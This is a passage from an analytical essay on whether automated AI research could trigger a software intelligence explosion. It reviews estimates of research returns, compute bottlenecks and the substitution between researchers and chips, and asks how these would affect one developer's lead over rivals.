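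*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models such effects in a race between two economic blocs. Its equations directly track the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. The quality gap may shrink on its own as knowledge spreads. If it shrank by about 14% a year, it would halve in five years. It may also widen on its own because better AI helps to build better AI, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion.

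The quality gap and the gap in use can sustain each other even if each would shrink on its own. Better AI gets used more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. The gaps grow if the product of these two effects exceeds the product of the two rates of decay. For example, if each gap alone would shrink by 14% a year, both will widen if each adds more than 14% of its own size to the other every year. If hardware limits how widely a bloc can use AI, a similar loop arises when the leader spends its extra income on more hardware.

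Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for economic dominance but not necessary, because a leader could also pull away through ordinary investment and learning. The claim that it is sufficient is weaker than it sounds. One number in the equations combines the effects of self-improvement and the spread of knowledge, and an intelligence explosion is defined as this number being positive. An explosion therefore produces dominance if self-improvement outpaces copying, but whether it would is the point in dispute. Sytsma also notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap could end up very large but finite instead of growing forever.

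The growth law and Sytsma's equations both treat research effort as automatic, but companies choose how much to invest, and their choices depend on their position in the race. Economists have long studied whether these choices widen the leader's advantage. *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993), for example, examines whether the gap between two firms tends to grow or shrink.

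Either the leader or the follower could have reason to try harder. A firm with a market to itself usually earns more than two competitors would earn between them, so a leader may have more to lose from being caught than its rival would gain by catching up, which gives it a reason to outspend the rival. But much of what a leader earns from a better product replaces sales of its own existing product, while a follower takes sales from other firms. If this second effect is stronger, the follower will try harder. High research returns make each side's effort more productive, but they don't determine which side will put in more.

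*Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes several features of the market for AI models that favour a leader. Training a model has a high fixed cost, while running it costs comparatively little, which favours companies with many customers. Better models also attract more users, whose data improve the models, and users find it inconvenient to switch. The article also describes "intelligence feedback loops", in which a company uses its advanced AI to develop the next generation faster and may pull far ahead. Of these features, only the feedback loops depend on AI doing AI research.

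Despite these advantages, the best-documented early lead did not last. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other language model in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' preferences. OpenAI had improved its models and still ranked first, but users preferred its best model to Google DeepMind's only about 55% of the time. xAI, which ranked third, had been founded 17 months before it released its model.

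This is evidence against the idea that fast progress always favours the leader. It is weaker evidence about a software intelligence explosion, because people were still doing most of the research and the developers were far from isolated. Under those conditions, the growth law does not predict that a leader would pull away.

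## How large are the returns to AI research?

Whether AI progress can keep accelerating on its own and whether an isolated leader's lead would widen both depend on r, the returns to AI research. Nobody can yet observe r under full automation, because people still do much of AI research. Economists instead estimate it from past research, done mostly by people, and assume that AI systems will find new ideas as hard to come by as people have.

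### Dividing one growth rate by another

If software efficiency doubles three times while research input doubles twice, r is 1.5. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this calculation the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production*. It gives a rough estimate if both quantities have grown steadily for long enough. With more data, they fit the full growth law to a technology's history, allowing for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. The chess program Stockfish had such a jump in 2020, when its developers added neural networks.

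In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson apply the naive method to algorithms of every kind. For the median type of algorithm, efficiency on large problems improved by about 28% a year over several decades, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. But close to half of the types barely improved, and for those the same calculation gives an r near zero.

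For fields closer to AI, the estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the technology. Its central values are 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle called Boolean satisfiability.

Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures by judgement. Measures of training efficiency leave out gains from later steps, such as fine-tuning, and counting those gains might double r. Counting new abilities, which the measures also leave out, might double it again. This gives a range of 1 to 4. Some past progress probably came from having more chips for experiments, so holding chips constant lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2. Each adjustment is large enough to move most of the measured values across the threshold of 1.

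Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated the returns separately for language models and computer vision in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI. Tadepalli compares the main published estimates with a new estimate of 1.07.

| Estimate | Domain | Central r | Range | Lowered to allow for fixed experimental compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 | No |
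| Eth and Davidson, chips held constant | Several kinds of software | None given | 0.5 to 2 | Yes |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Yes |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | No |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | No |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | No |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | No |

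The central values run from 0.83 to 1.89, and only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The estimates are not all independent. For example, Eth and Davidson's figure for image recognition and part of Tadepalli's average both use the finding that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months. It also matters whether an estimate allows for experiments (last column), because 1.2 after that allowance is a much stronger result than 1.26 before it.

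### What counts as research?

The main difficulty in estimating r is deciding whose work to count. For chess programs, Erdil and colleagues point out that the input could be the few people who write the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. Counting only that group therefore gives a lower r, since the same progress is divided by faster growth in input.

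Other inputs, such as ideas from neighbouring fields or the chips used for experiments, are easy to miss. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had the same problem when they studied research productivity across the economy. They wanted to include the falling price of light but could not work out how to count the relevant research, because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the decline.

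Erdil and colleagues find that the data often don't show which measure of research input is right. The correct measure should predict progress best, but in many of their cases no measure predicts it significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect at all. Research presumably does have an effect, but if researchers can't detect it in the data, they can hardly use the same data to tell whether r is 0.8 or 1.3.

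Ho and Whitfill have similar doubts about their own figures. They measured research input for language models by counting published papers that covered both deep learning and language processing. This leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models adopted from computer vision. For output, they had only an average rate of improvement over the whole period, so they had to assume steady progress.

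Another estimate measures input by OpenAI's spending. From late 2022, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute took roughly two thirds of the research budget, so combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of training language models improved about threefold a year, which puts r at about 0.96. But this compares the whole industry's progress with one company's inputs, and that company learned a good deal from academic research. Academic staff and compute probably grew more slowly, so a broader measure of input would give a higher r.

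All of these figures come from years when compute was growing quickly. If compute stopped growing and only the number of AI researchers increased, Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds share for compute would cut r to a third of its value. Their estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, and their computer vision estimate from 1.26 to 0.42. With the equal split between compute and researchers that Davidson and Houlden assume, the language figure would be 0.95. So even the highest central estimate in the table drops below 1 once experiments count as an input, unless the new abilities that Eth and Davidson add make up the difference. The right size of this adjustment depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

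### Would experiments give a better answer?

Ho and Whitfill think the model would have a problem even with better data. Economists designed the growth law for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, research labour might grow by several orders of magnitude within a few years, and nobody has observed how progress responds to such rapid growth.

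The growth law also treats better AI as equivalent to more AI, but Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little. Accounting for differences in intelligence could raise r, if one brilliant researcher is worth more than many mediocre ones. It could also lower r, because intelligence may have improved more slowly than efficiency.

They therefore propose experiments rather than more statistical analysis of historical data. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group improves its algorithms. If the groups with small budgets did nearly as well, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle to progress. Another would measure the gains from better training data separately from the gains from better algorithms. Tests of whether methods that work on small models also work on large ones would show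 how much researchers can learn with little compute.

At the scale that matters most, the last kind of test requires enough compute to train a leading model, so only a few companies could run it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest some less demanding substitutes. Companies could vary the amount of AI labour that teams receive, which is easier than reassigning people. They could also ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but they would concern the inputs to a single company's research, which the published estimates largely lack.

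### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli addresses the problem of counting copies by splitting r in two. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces the single level of software with two quantities, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research output AI produces on those tasks per unit of compute used to run it.

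Research needs all of its tasks done, and more work on one only partly makes up for too little on another. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and becomes so efficient that they take effectively no resources. Even if people then concentrate on the other half, research output could rise at most about sixfold under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. So efficiency alone can't sustain acceleration while people still have to do some of the tasks.

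Capability gains alone fail for a different reason, which is that they don't raise the limit on a company's research labour. Imagine a company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. If its AI learns to do more kinds of task, the company can use this labour more flexibly, but it still has the equivalent of at most 2,000 researchers. As ideas get harder to find, a research force of fixed size makes slower and slower progress. Efficiency gains let the same chips do the work of more researchers, so they play much the same role as population growth in an ordinary economy.

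An explosion therefore requires both efficiency returns and capability returns to be above 1. Efficiency returns measure how many times AI's output per unit of compute doubles when research input doubles. Capability returns measure how many times the limit set by the remaining human tasks doubles for the same increase in input.

The division only partly solves the original problem. Tadepalli counts improvement at a task AI can already do as an efficiency gain, so enough mediocre work on a task can still equal excellent work. This is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole, but it might not hold for tasks such as choosing which ideas to pursue.

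### Tadepalli's six inputs

Tadepalli estimates the two returns from six numbers, given here with the growth rates converted into doublings a year.

| Input | Central value | Range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 1.3 doublings a year | 0.6 to 2.9 | Four estimates of the falling compute needed for a fixed result |
| Growth in research labour | 1.2 doublings a year | 0.9 to 1.7 | Staff numbers at leading AI companies |
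| Growth in the length of tasks AI can do | 2.8 doublings a year | 2.3 to 3.4 | Tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI |
| Share of that growth due to software | 46% | 31% to 71% | Comparison with growth in training compute |
| How quickly longer tasks become rarer (tail index) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Times that skilled people took on METR's tasks |
| How well research tasks replace one another | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Earlier models of AI and economic growth |

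The first two inputs give the efficiency returns. Before rounding, these are 1.33 doublings of efficiency divided by 1.24 doublings of labour, or 1.07. Lowering the returns by about 6% would bring them below the threshold and rule out an explosion in the model.

The result depends heavily on how Tadepalli combines the four estimates of efficiency growth. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, after removing the effect of better hardware. Used alone, this estimate would give returns of 1.36. The other three share the remaining weight equally. Used alone, the estimates based on falling training compute would give 1.15 for language models and 1.07 for image recognition. The last estimate counts only language model improvements that help equally at every scale, and would give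 0.1. Leaving it out would raise the combined figure from 1.07 to 1.26.

Counting experimental compute as part of research input would lower the figure to 0.8, because spending on compute has grown faster than staff numbers. Tadepalli treats this as the most cautious measure of research input and uses labour alone as the central case.

Estimating capability returns takes more steps, since no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. METR measures how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. This time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software, or about 1.3 doublings a year.

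The tail index determines how much more of the research AI can do as it handles longer tasks. At an index of 1.31, each doubling of task length lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Each doubling of research input then cuts the human share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the limit on research output about 11-fold. That is about three and a half doublings, which gives the central estimate of 3.45. One doubling would have been enough to keep up with the increase in input.

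This seems to leave plenty of room for error, but some of the inputs are weak. Only 15 of the tasks that METR timed took people longer than four hours, and those 15 determine the tail index. None took longer than 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can last months. If the calculation starts at one hour instead of four, the tail index falls to 0.52 and capability returns fall to about 1.4. Capability returns are also about 1.4 if the calculation still starts at four hours but tasks can't replace one another at all. With both changes, they fall to about 0.5, so low capability returns could still prevent an explosion.

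### What 49% of simulated draws means

To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both capability and efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. Only capability returns did in 37%, only efficiency returns did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws.

The 49% is the share of draws, from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, that lead to an explosion. Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an explosion, and different choices would give a different share. For example, Tadepalli draws the substitution figure evenly from 0 to 0.83, although nobody has measured it for AI research.

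Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better forecasts therefore depend mainly on finding out how quickly the cost of running AI at a given level of performance is falling.

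The model leaves out experimental compute, which probably makes it too optimistic. But AI never takes over every research task in the model, and better-than-human judgement counts only as extra efficiency, which may make it too pessimistic. The price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff data go back to late 2022, so a change in the pace of hiring between those periods would distort the ratio.

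### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues use a different test, based on how much each improvement in AI adds to research now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. In past data, tripling training compute has coincided with a rise of about seven points on the index. They assume tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

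They also estimate that efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 1. On these figures, AI alone could keep up the pace only if a seven-point improvement tripled research effort, or increased it by about 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did little to speed up engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

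Even 9% per point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain, and labour is only part of research effort. If labour counts for a third, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point.

However, each successive point seems to contribute more. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could therefore understate what the latest point adds, and they don't rule out the feedback crossing the threshold soon.

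The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on efficiency growth, the same poorly measured number that affects Tadepalli's results most. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of this growth that range from 1.5-fold a year, for training small models, to tenfold a year, for all kinds of software progress. The tenfold estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If it is right and research input has only tripled each year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which the rough figure of 9% would exceed. At 1.5-fold, the threshold would be over 40%.

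AI companies hold the data that would help most. Cunningham and colleagues infer that one point on the index is equivalent to having roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers, based on studies of how developers can trade compute for training a model against compute for running it. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the effect on total research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. For one point to raise total research effort by 15%, that share would have to be at least about half, but no company publishes its share.

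### Why the two calibrations give different answers

Cunningham and colleagues find feedback well short of the threshold, while Tadepalli finds an explosion in about half of the draws. Their estimates of returns are close, at about 1 for Cunningham and colleagues and 1.07 for Tadepalli. Their results differ mainly because they disagree about how much improved software adds to research effort.

In Tadepalli's extrapolation of current trends, AI takes over more tasks until its labour accounts for most of the growth in research, and each doubling of efficiency doubles that labour. Cunningham and colleagues study companies that still depend on people and experiments, where a better model adds only modestly to research. On their figures, the strength of the feedback is the product of the return to research (1), the extra research from each point of model improvement (about 0.09), and the points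 gained from better algorithms (6.5 for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency). The product is a little under 0.6, and self-sustaining acceleration requires more than 1.

If AI did all the research, and if experiments needed no extra chips, as in the simple growth law, the last two factors would multiply to 1. The test would be whether r exceeds 1, much like Tadepalli's efficiency condition. Feedback that is too weak today could therefore become self-sustaining later, even if ideas became no easier or harder to find. A negative result now is weak evidence about the period after full automation, when a decisive lead would be most likely to develop.

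### What a value near 1 means for pace and lead

Plausible values of r range from well below 1 to well above it. If developers are isolated and equally equipped, evidence about r should therefore shift forecasts of acceleration and of a widening lead in the same direction. In Tadepalli's model, learning that efficiency growth is in the fastest fifth of its range should raise a forecaster's probability of acceleration from 49% to 85%. If developers don't copy each other, the probability that a leader would keep pulling away should rise by the same amount.

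This link exists partly because the value of r is uncertain. If researchers established that r was 0.7, for example, r would no longer be a reason to expect the two outcomes to occur together. Any remaining link would have to come from something else, such as the initial jump when a developer automates its research.

An r just above 1 would also make little practical difference. With Davidson and Houlden's central value for the gain from parallel labour, software would have to double about 50 times at an r of 1.07 before the pace of progress doubled. Those doublings would use up almost all the improvement possible under even their most generous ceiling. At an r of 1.5, the pace would double after ten doublings of software, or roughly a thousandfold improvement.

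The share of Tadepalli's simulation draws that produce an explosion therefore overstates how often returns alone would make progress dramatically faster or turn a small lead into a huge one. If the simulated efficiency returns roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then the published interval implies that about a fifth exceed 1.5 and fewer than a tenth exceed 2.

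## Would a shortage of compute stop the acceleration?

The simple growth law treats researchers as the only input to research. A shortage of chips could slow or stop the acceleration even when that law predicts an explosion.

### Three uses of chips

AI companies use their research chips to test ideas, run the AI systems that do research, and train the final model. Cunningham and colleagues treat a shortage of chips for each use as a separate possible bottleneck.

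Experiments appear to take the largest share of research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Epoch AI found that final runs also used less than half of research compute at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If AI researchers produced ideas faster than a company could test them, untested ideas would pile up.

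The number of available chips limits how many AI researchers can run at once. Better software lets the same chips run more of them, but a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Running AI agents for longer may also bring diminishing returns. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, an AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. It found cheap improvements at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, whereas the returns to human labour fell much more slowly. This was one run on one narrow task, and a better agent might have kept making progress.

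Final training uses fewer chips, but it could still become a bottleneck if new algorithms help only in training runs too large for the company to carry out. AI researchers might then make many discoveries that the company couldn't use.

### Ten times the researchers on the same chips

How much a fixed stock of chips slows research depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The usual formula, with labour and experimental compute equally important at the start, is:

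research output = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Compute and labour are measured relative to today, so both start at 1. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. With ten times the researchers and the same compute, the bracket is half of 1 plus half of 0.1, or 0.55, so research output is 1/0.55, or about 1.8 times today's level. The table shows research output, relative to today, for other values of σ.

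| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below 1, adding researchers while compute stays fixed cannot raise output above a certain limit. Values of σ from 0.71 to 1 give similar results for a tenfold increase in researchers but very different results for a thousandfold increase. Labour and compute changed by much smaller proportions in past research, so it gives little idea of what would happen in an explosion.

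Estimates from the wider economy suggest a tight limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, cites an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Other economic estimates imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. The ceiling also depends on compute's initial share of research effort. If that share is two thirds instead of half, as Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI suggest, the ceiling at a σ of 0.83 falls from 32 to about 8 times today's pace.

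Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how self-sustaining acceleration depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the usual condition that r exceeds 1 applies. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 after allowing for labour's share of research. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops rising, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. A σ below 1 could therefore prevent an explosion even if both of Tadepalli's conditions held.

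Acceleration can end long before research reaches its ceiling. With Davidson and Houlden's central values, progress accelerates only while 1% more AI researchers add at least 0.42% to research effort. At a σ of 1, they always add 0.5%. At a σ of 0.83, they add 0.5% at first, but this falls below 0.42% once the number of researchers has grown about fivefold. Davidson and Houlden's scenario begins with a 900-fold increase in research labour, so at a σ of 0.83 progress would jump and then immediately start to slow down. Progress would keep accelerating after the jump only if σ were about 0.95 or higher. With r at the top of their range, progress would still accelerate after the jump at a σ of 0.83, but only until software had improved another tenfold.

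### What four companies' spending shows

To estimate σ for AI research, Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. Over the period they study, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If σ is 2, a company trying to keep its costs down will use about 2% more compute per researcher for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. If σ is near zero, it will hardly change the mix. At their baseline estimate of 2.58, research labor would be a good substitute for compute, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

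The alternative model assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. As models grew, each such experiment needed more compute, so its price rose faster than wages even though each calculation got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

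The two models imply different reasons why companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In one, the relevant input is calculation, which had become cheaper, so the growing share suggests that compute can easily replace labour. In the other, the relevant input is large experiments, which had become more expensive, so the growing share suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

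Whitfill and Wu have no direct data on research compute. They assume that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect their estimates if it stayed the same, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption is a bigger problem for the alternative model, which is supposed to measure the relationship between two inputs. One of those inputs is the number of large experiments, and the assumption makes that number constant.

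Taking the size of training runs into account lowers the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. This counts against the baseline, because the adjustment shouldn't change the estimate if only the amount of calculation matters. The baseline also falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is on the other side of the threshold. At 0.89, the ceiling would be over 300 times today's pace, but progress in Davidson and Houlden's central case would still slow down after the initial jump.

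The data are too limited to show which model is right, because they cover only four companies, whose training runs grew throughout the period. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They say it is unclear whether research needs more experimental compute as final training runs get larger.

### Could researchers manage with fewer chips?

Davidson gives several reasons why compute might limit AI research less than it limits manufacturing. One is that researchers could run smaller experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. This would speed up research, but researchers would have to learn from ever smaller experiments, relative to the final model, to keep compute from becoming a bottleneck again.

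Davidson also argues that if large experiments were essential, progress should already have slowed. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run ever fewer experiments of nearly full size. This is a good objection to a strict bottleneck, though it may not apply to the leading developers, which have been getting a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole.

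Efficiency gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The supply of experiments then grows along with the supply of AI researchers, and in Davidson and Houlden's central case r would go back up from 1.2 to 2.4. However, the same gain also makes the company's best model more capable. If researchers need to experiment on models close to the best one, each test will take as much compute as before. Much of the disagreement about compute is therefore about whether researchers can learn how to improve future models by experimenting on older, less capable ones.

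Better researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, make fewer mistakes and stop unpromising runs early. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Estimates of σ from other industries measure the effect of more workers, not better ones, so they may be too low for AI research. But once researchers design experiments as well as anyone can, they will need more experiments to keep up the pace, because ideas will still be getting harder to find.

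Some improvements, such as better programs around a model, may need few large experiments. AI companies could also reorganise their research to use abundant labour. Economic estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms invent production methods that rely less on whatever is scarce. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could make such changes in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if finding research methods that use less compute itself takes many experiments.

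Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, mainly because lower values would prevent even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers from speeding up progress more than about thirtyfold, a limit Davidson finds somewhat implausible. This estimate is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, not a measurement. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing chips.

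Davidson expects a σ in this range to make little difference until the number of researchers has grown about 100,000-fold. He may be right that it makes little difference to whether progress is fast. But with a thousand times as many researchers, progress would already be only a third as fast at a σ of 0.83 as at 1, and at Davidson and Houlden's central values it would no longer be accelerating.

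### Do better algorithms need bigger training runs?

A shortage of chips could also make discoveries less valuable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train language models by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements each saved less than half of the compute. Together, the tested improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have given a factor of 21.7. Even with estimates for improvements they didn't test, the total for small models was less than 100-fold.

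Two changes seem to explain most of the difference between this figure and the much larger earlier estimate. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training compute typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,400-fold. Measured in doublings, the two changes account for 88% of that gain.

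Part of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from having more chips. In Gundlach and colleagues' illustration, if nobody invented anything after the transformer but companies kept training larger transformers, measured efficiency relative to LSTMs would still grow by about 63% a year. With a fixed stock of chips, that growth would stop. Estimates of r that credit this growth to research therefore overstate its value in a software intelligence explosion.

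The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest models had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. The study leaves out progress after 2023, including most of the recent gains from training by trial and error.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that small experiments may not reveal which ideas will matter at large scale, which weakens Davidson's argument for smaller tests. But their own work shows that small tests can be informative. They trained a range of tiny models and detected the transformer's growing advantage from the trend. They extrapolated a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels, close to an earlier estimate of 60-fold. However, they already knew which idea to test, while a company searching for the next transformer would have to pick it from many candidates.

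In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues accept that past gains favoured large training runs, and they give an extreme example of how this could stop an explosion. Suppose the available training compute caps how far better algorithms can improve AI. If the cap is at level 100, raising algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising them from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until more chips arrive.

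They also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because, with compute growing, those were the ones they looked for. If companies expected a fixed supply of chips, they might look for better ways to use small runs, as university researchers with few chips already do. Gundlach and colleagues can't rule this out, because they tested improvements that became standard while compute was growing rapidly. But nobody has shown that researchers would find comparable gains on a fixed stock of chips. The finding is therefore a reason to lower estimates of r, though it is hard to say by how much.

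### What a bottleneck does to the gap

If chips prevent an explosion, the gap between leader and follower behaves differently. Take the extreme case in which experiments alone set the pace, and extra AI researchers add nothing. With C as a developer's stock of chips, the growth law becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × C^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate now falls as software improves, so the capability lead from a head start shrinks over time. Suppose two developers have equal chips, software takes six months to double at first, and β is 0.25, so each later doubling takes about 19% longer than the last. A three-month head start gives a 1.4-fold capability lead at the beginning and a 1.2-fold lead three years later.

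A chip advantage doesn't fade in the same way. The ratio of the developers' software levels approaches the ratio of their chip counts, raised to the power λ/β. If λ/β is 1, a developer with ten times as many chips will eventually have software that is ten times as efficient. Running that software on ten times the chips gives it 100 times as much AI labour. A bottleneck makes the lead smaller than in the earlier model without one, where the software gap widened without limit, but a hundredfold advantage in AI labour could still matter a great deal.

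The shortage would also have to be severe to prevent a large lead in the short run. Suppose software was doubling every six months, and the leader automated its research three months before its rival. If the shortage limited progress to six times the previous pace, the leader would still be eightfold ahead when the rival automated. If it limited progress to twice the previous pace, the lead would be only twofold. If both developers had equal compute, either lead would then shrink as they slowed down.

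A lead in chips may last longer than a lead in algorithms because a rival can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. Epoch AI doubts that learning from other companies can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Even a rival that immediately understood a new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that new algorithms help more in larger runs, a small developer would also gain less than a large one from the same discovery.

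However, a developer that depends on rented chips may not keep its advantage. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It also reports that five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If chips decided who was ahead, these companies could narrow the gap by renting more chips to a developer that was behind. They would also have much of the power that a decisive lead is supposed to give the developer with the best software.

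Companies also overtake one another in building data centres. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that sites used or owned by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have each been the largest at some point. One American company's lead in chips over the others might therefore last only until a competitor opens its next site.

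The gap between the United States and China looks harder to close. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

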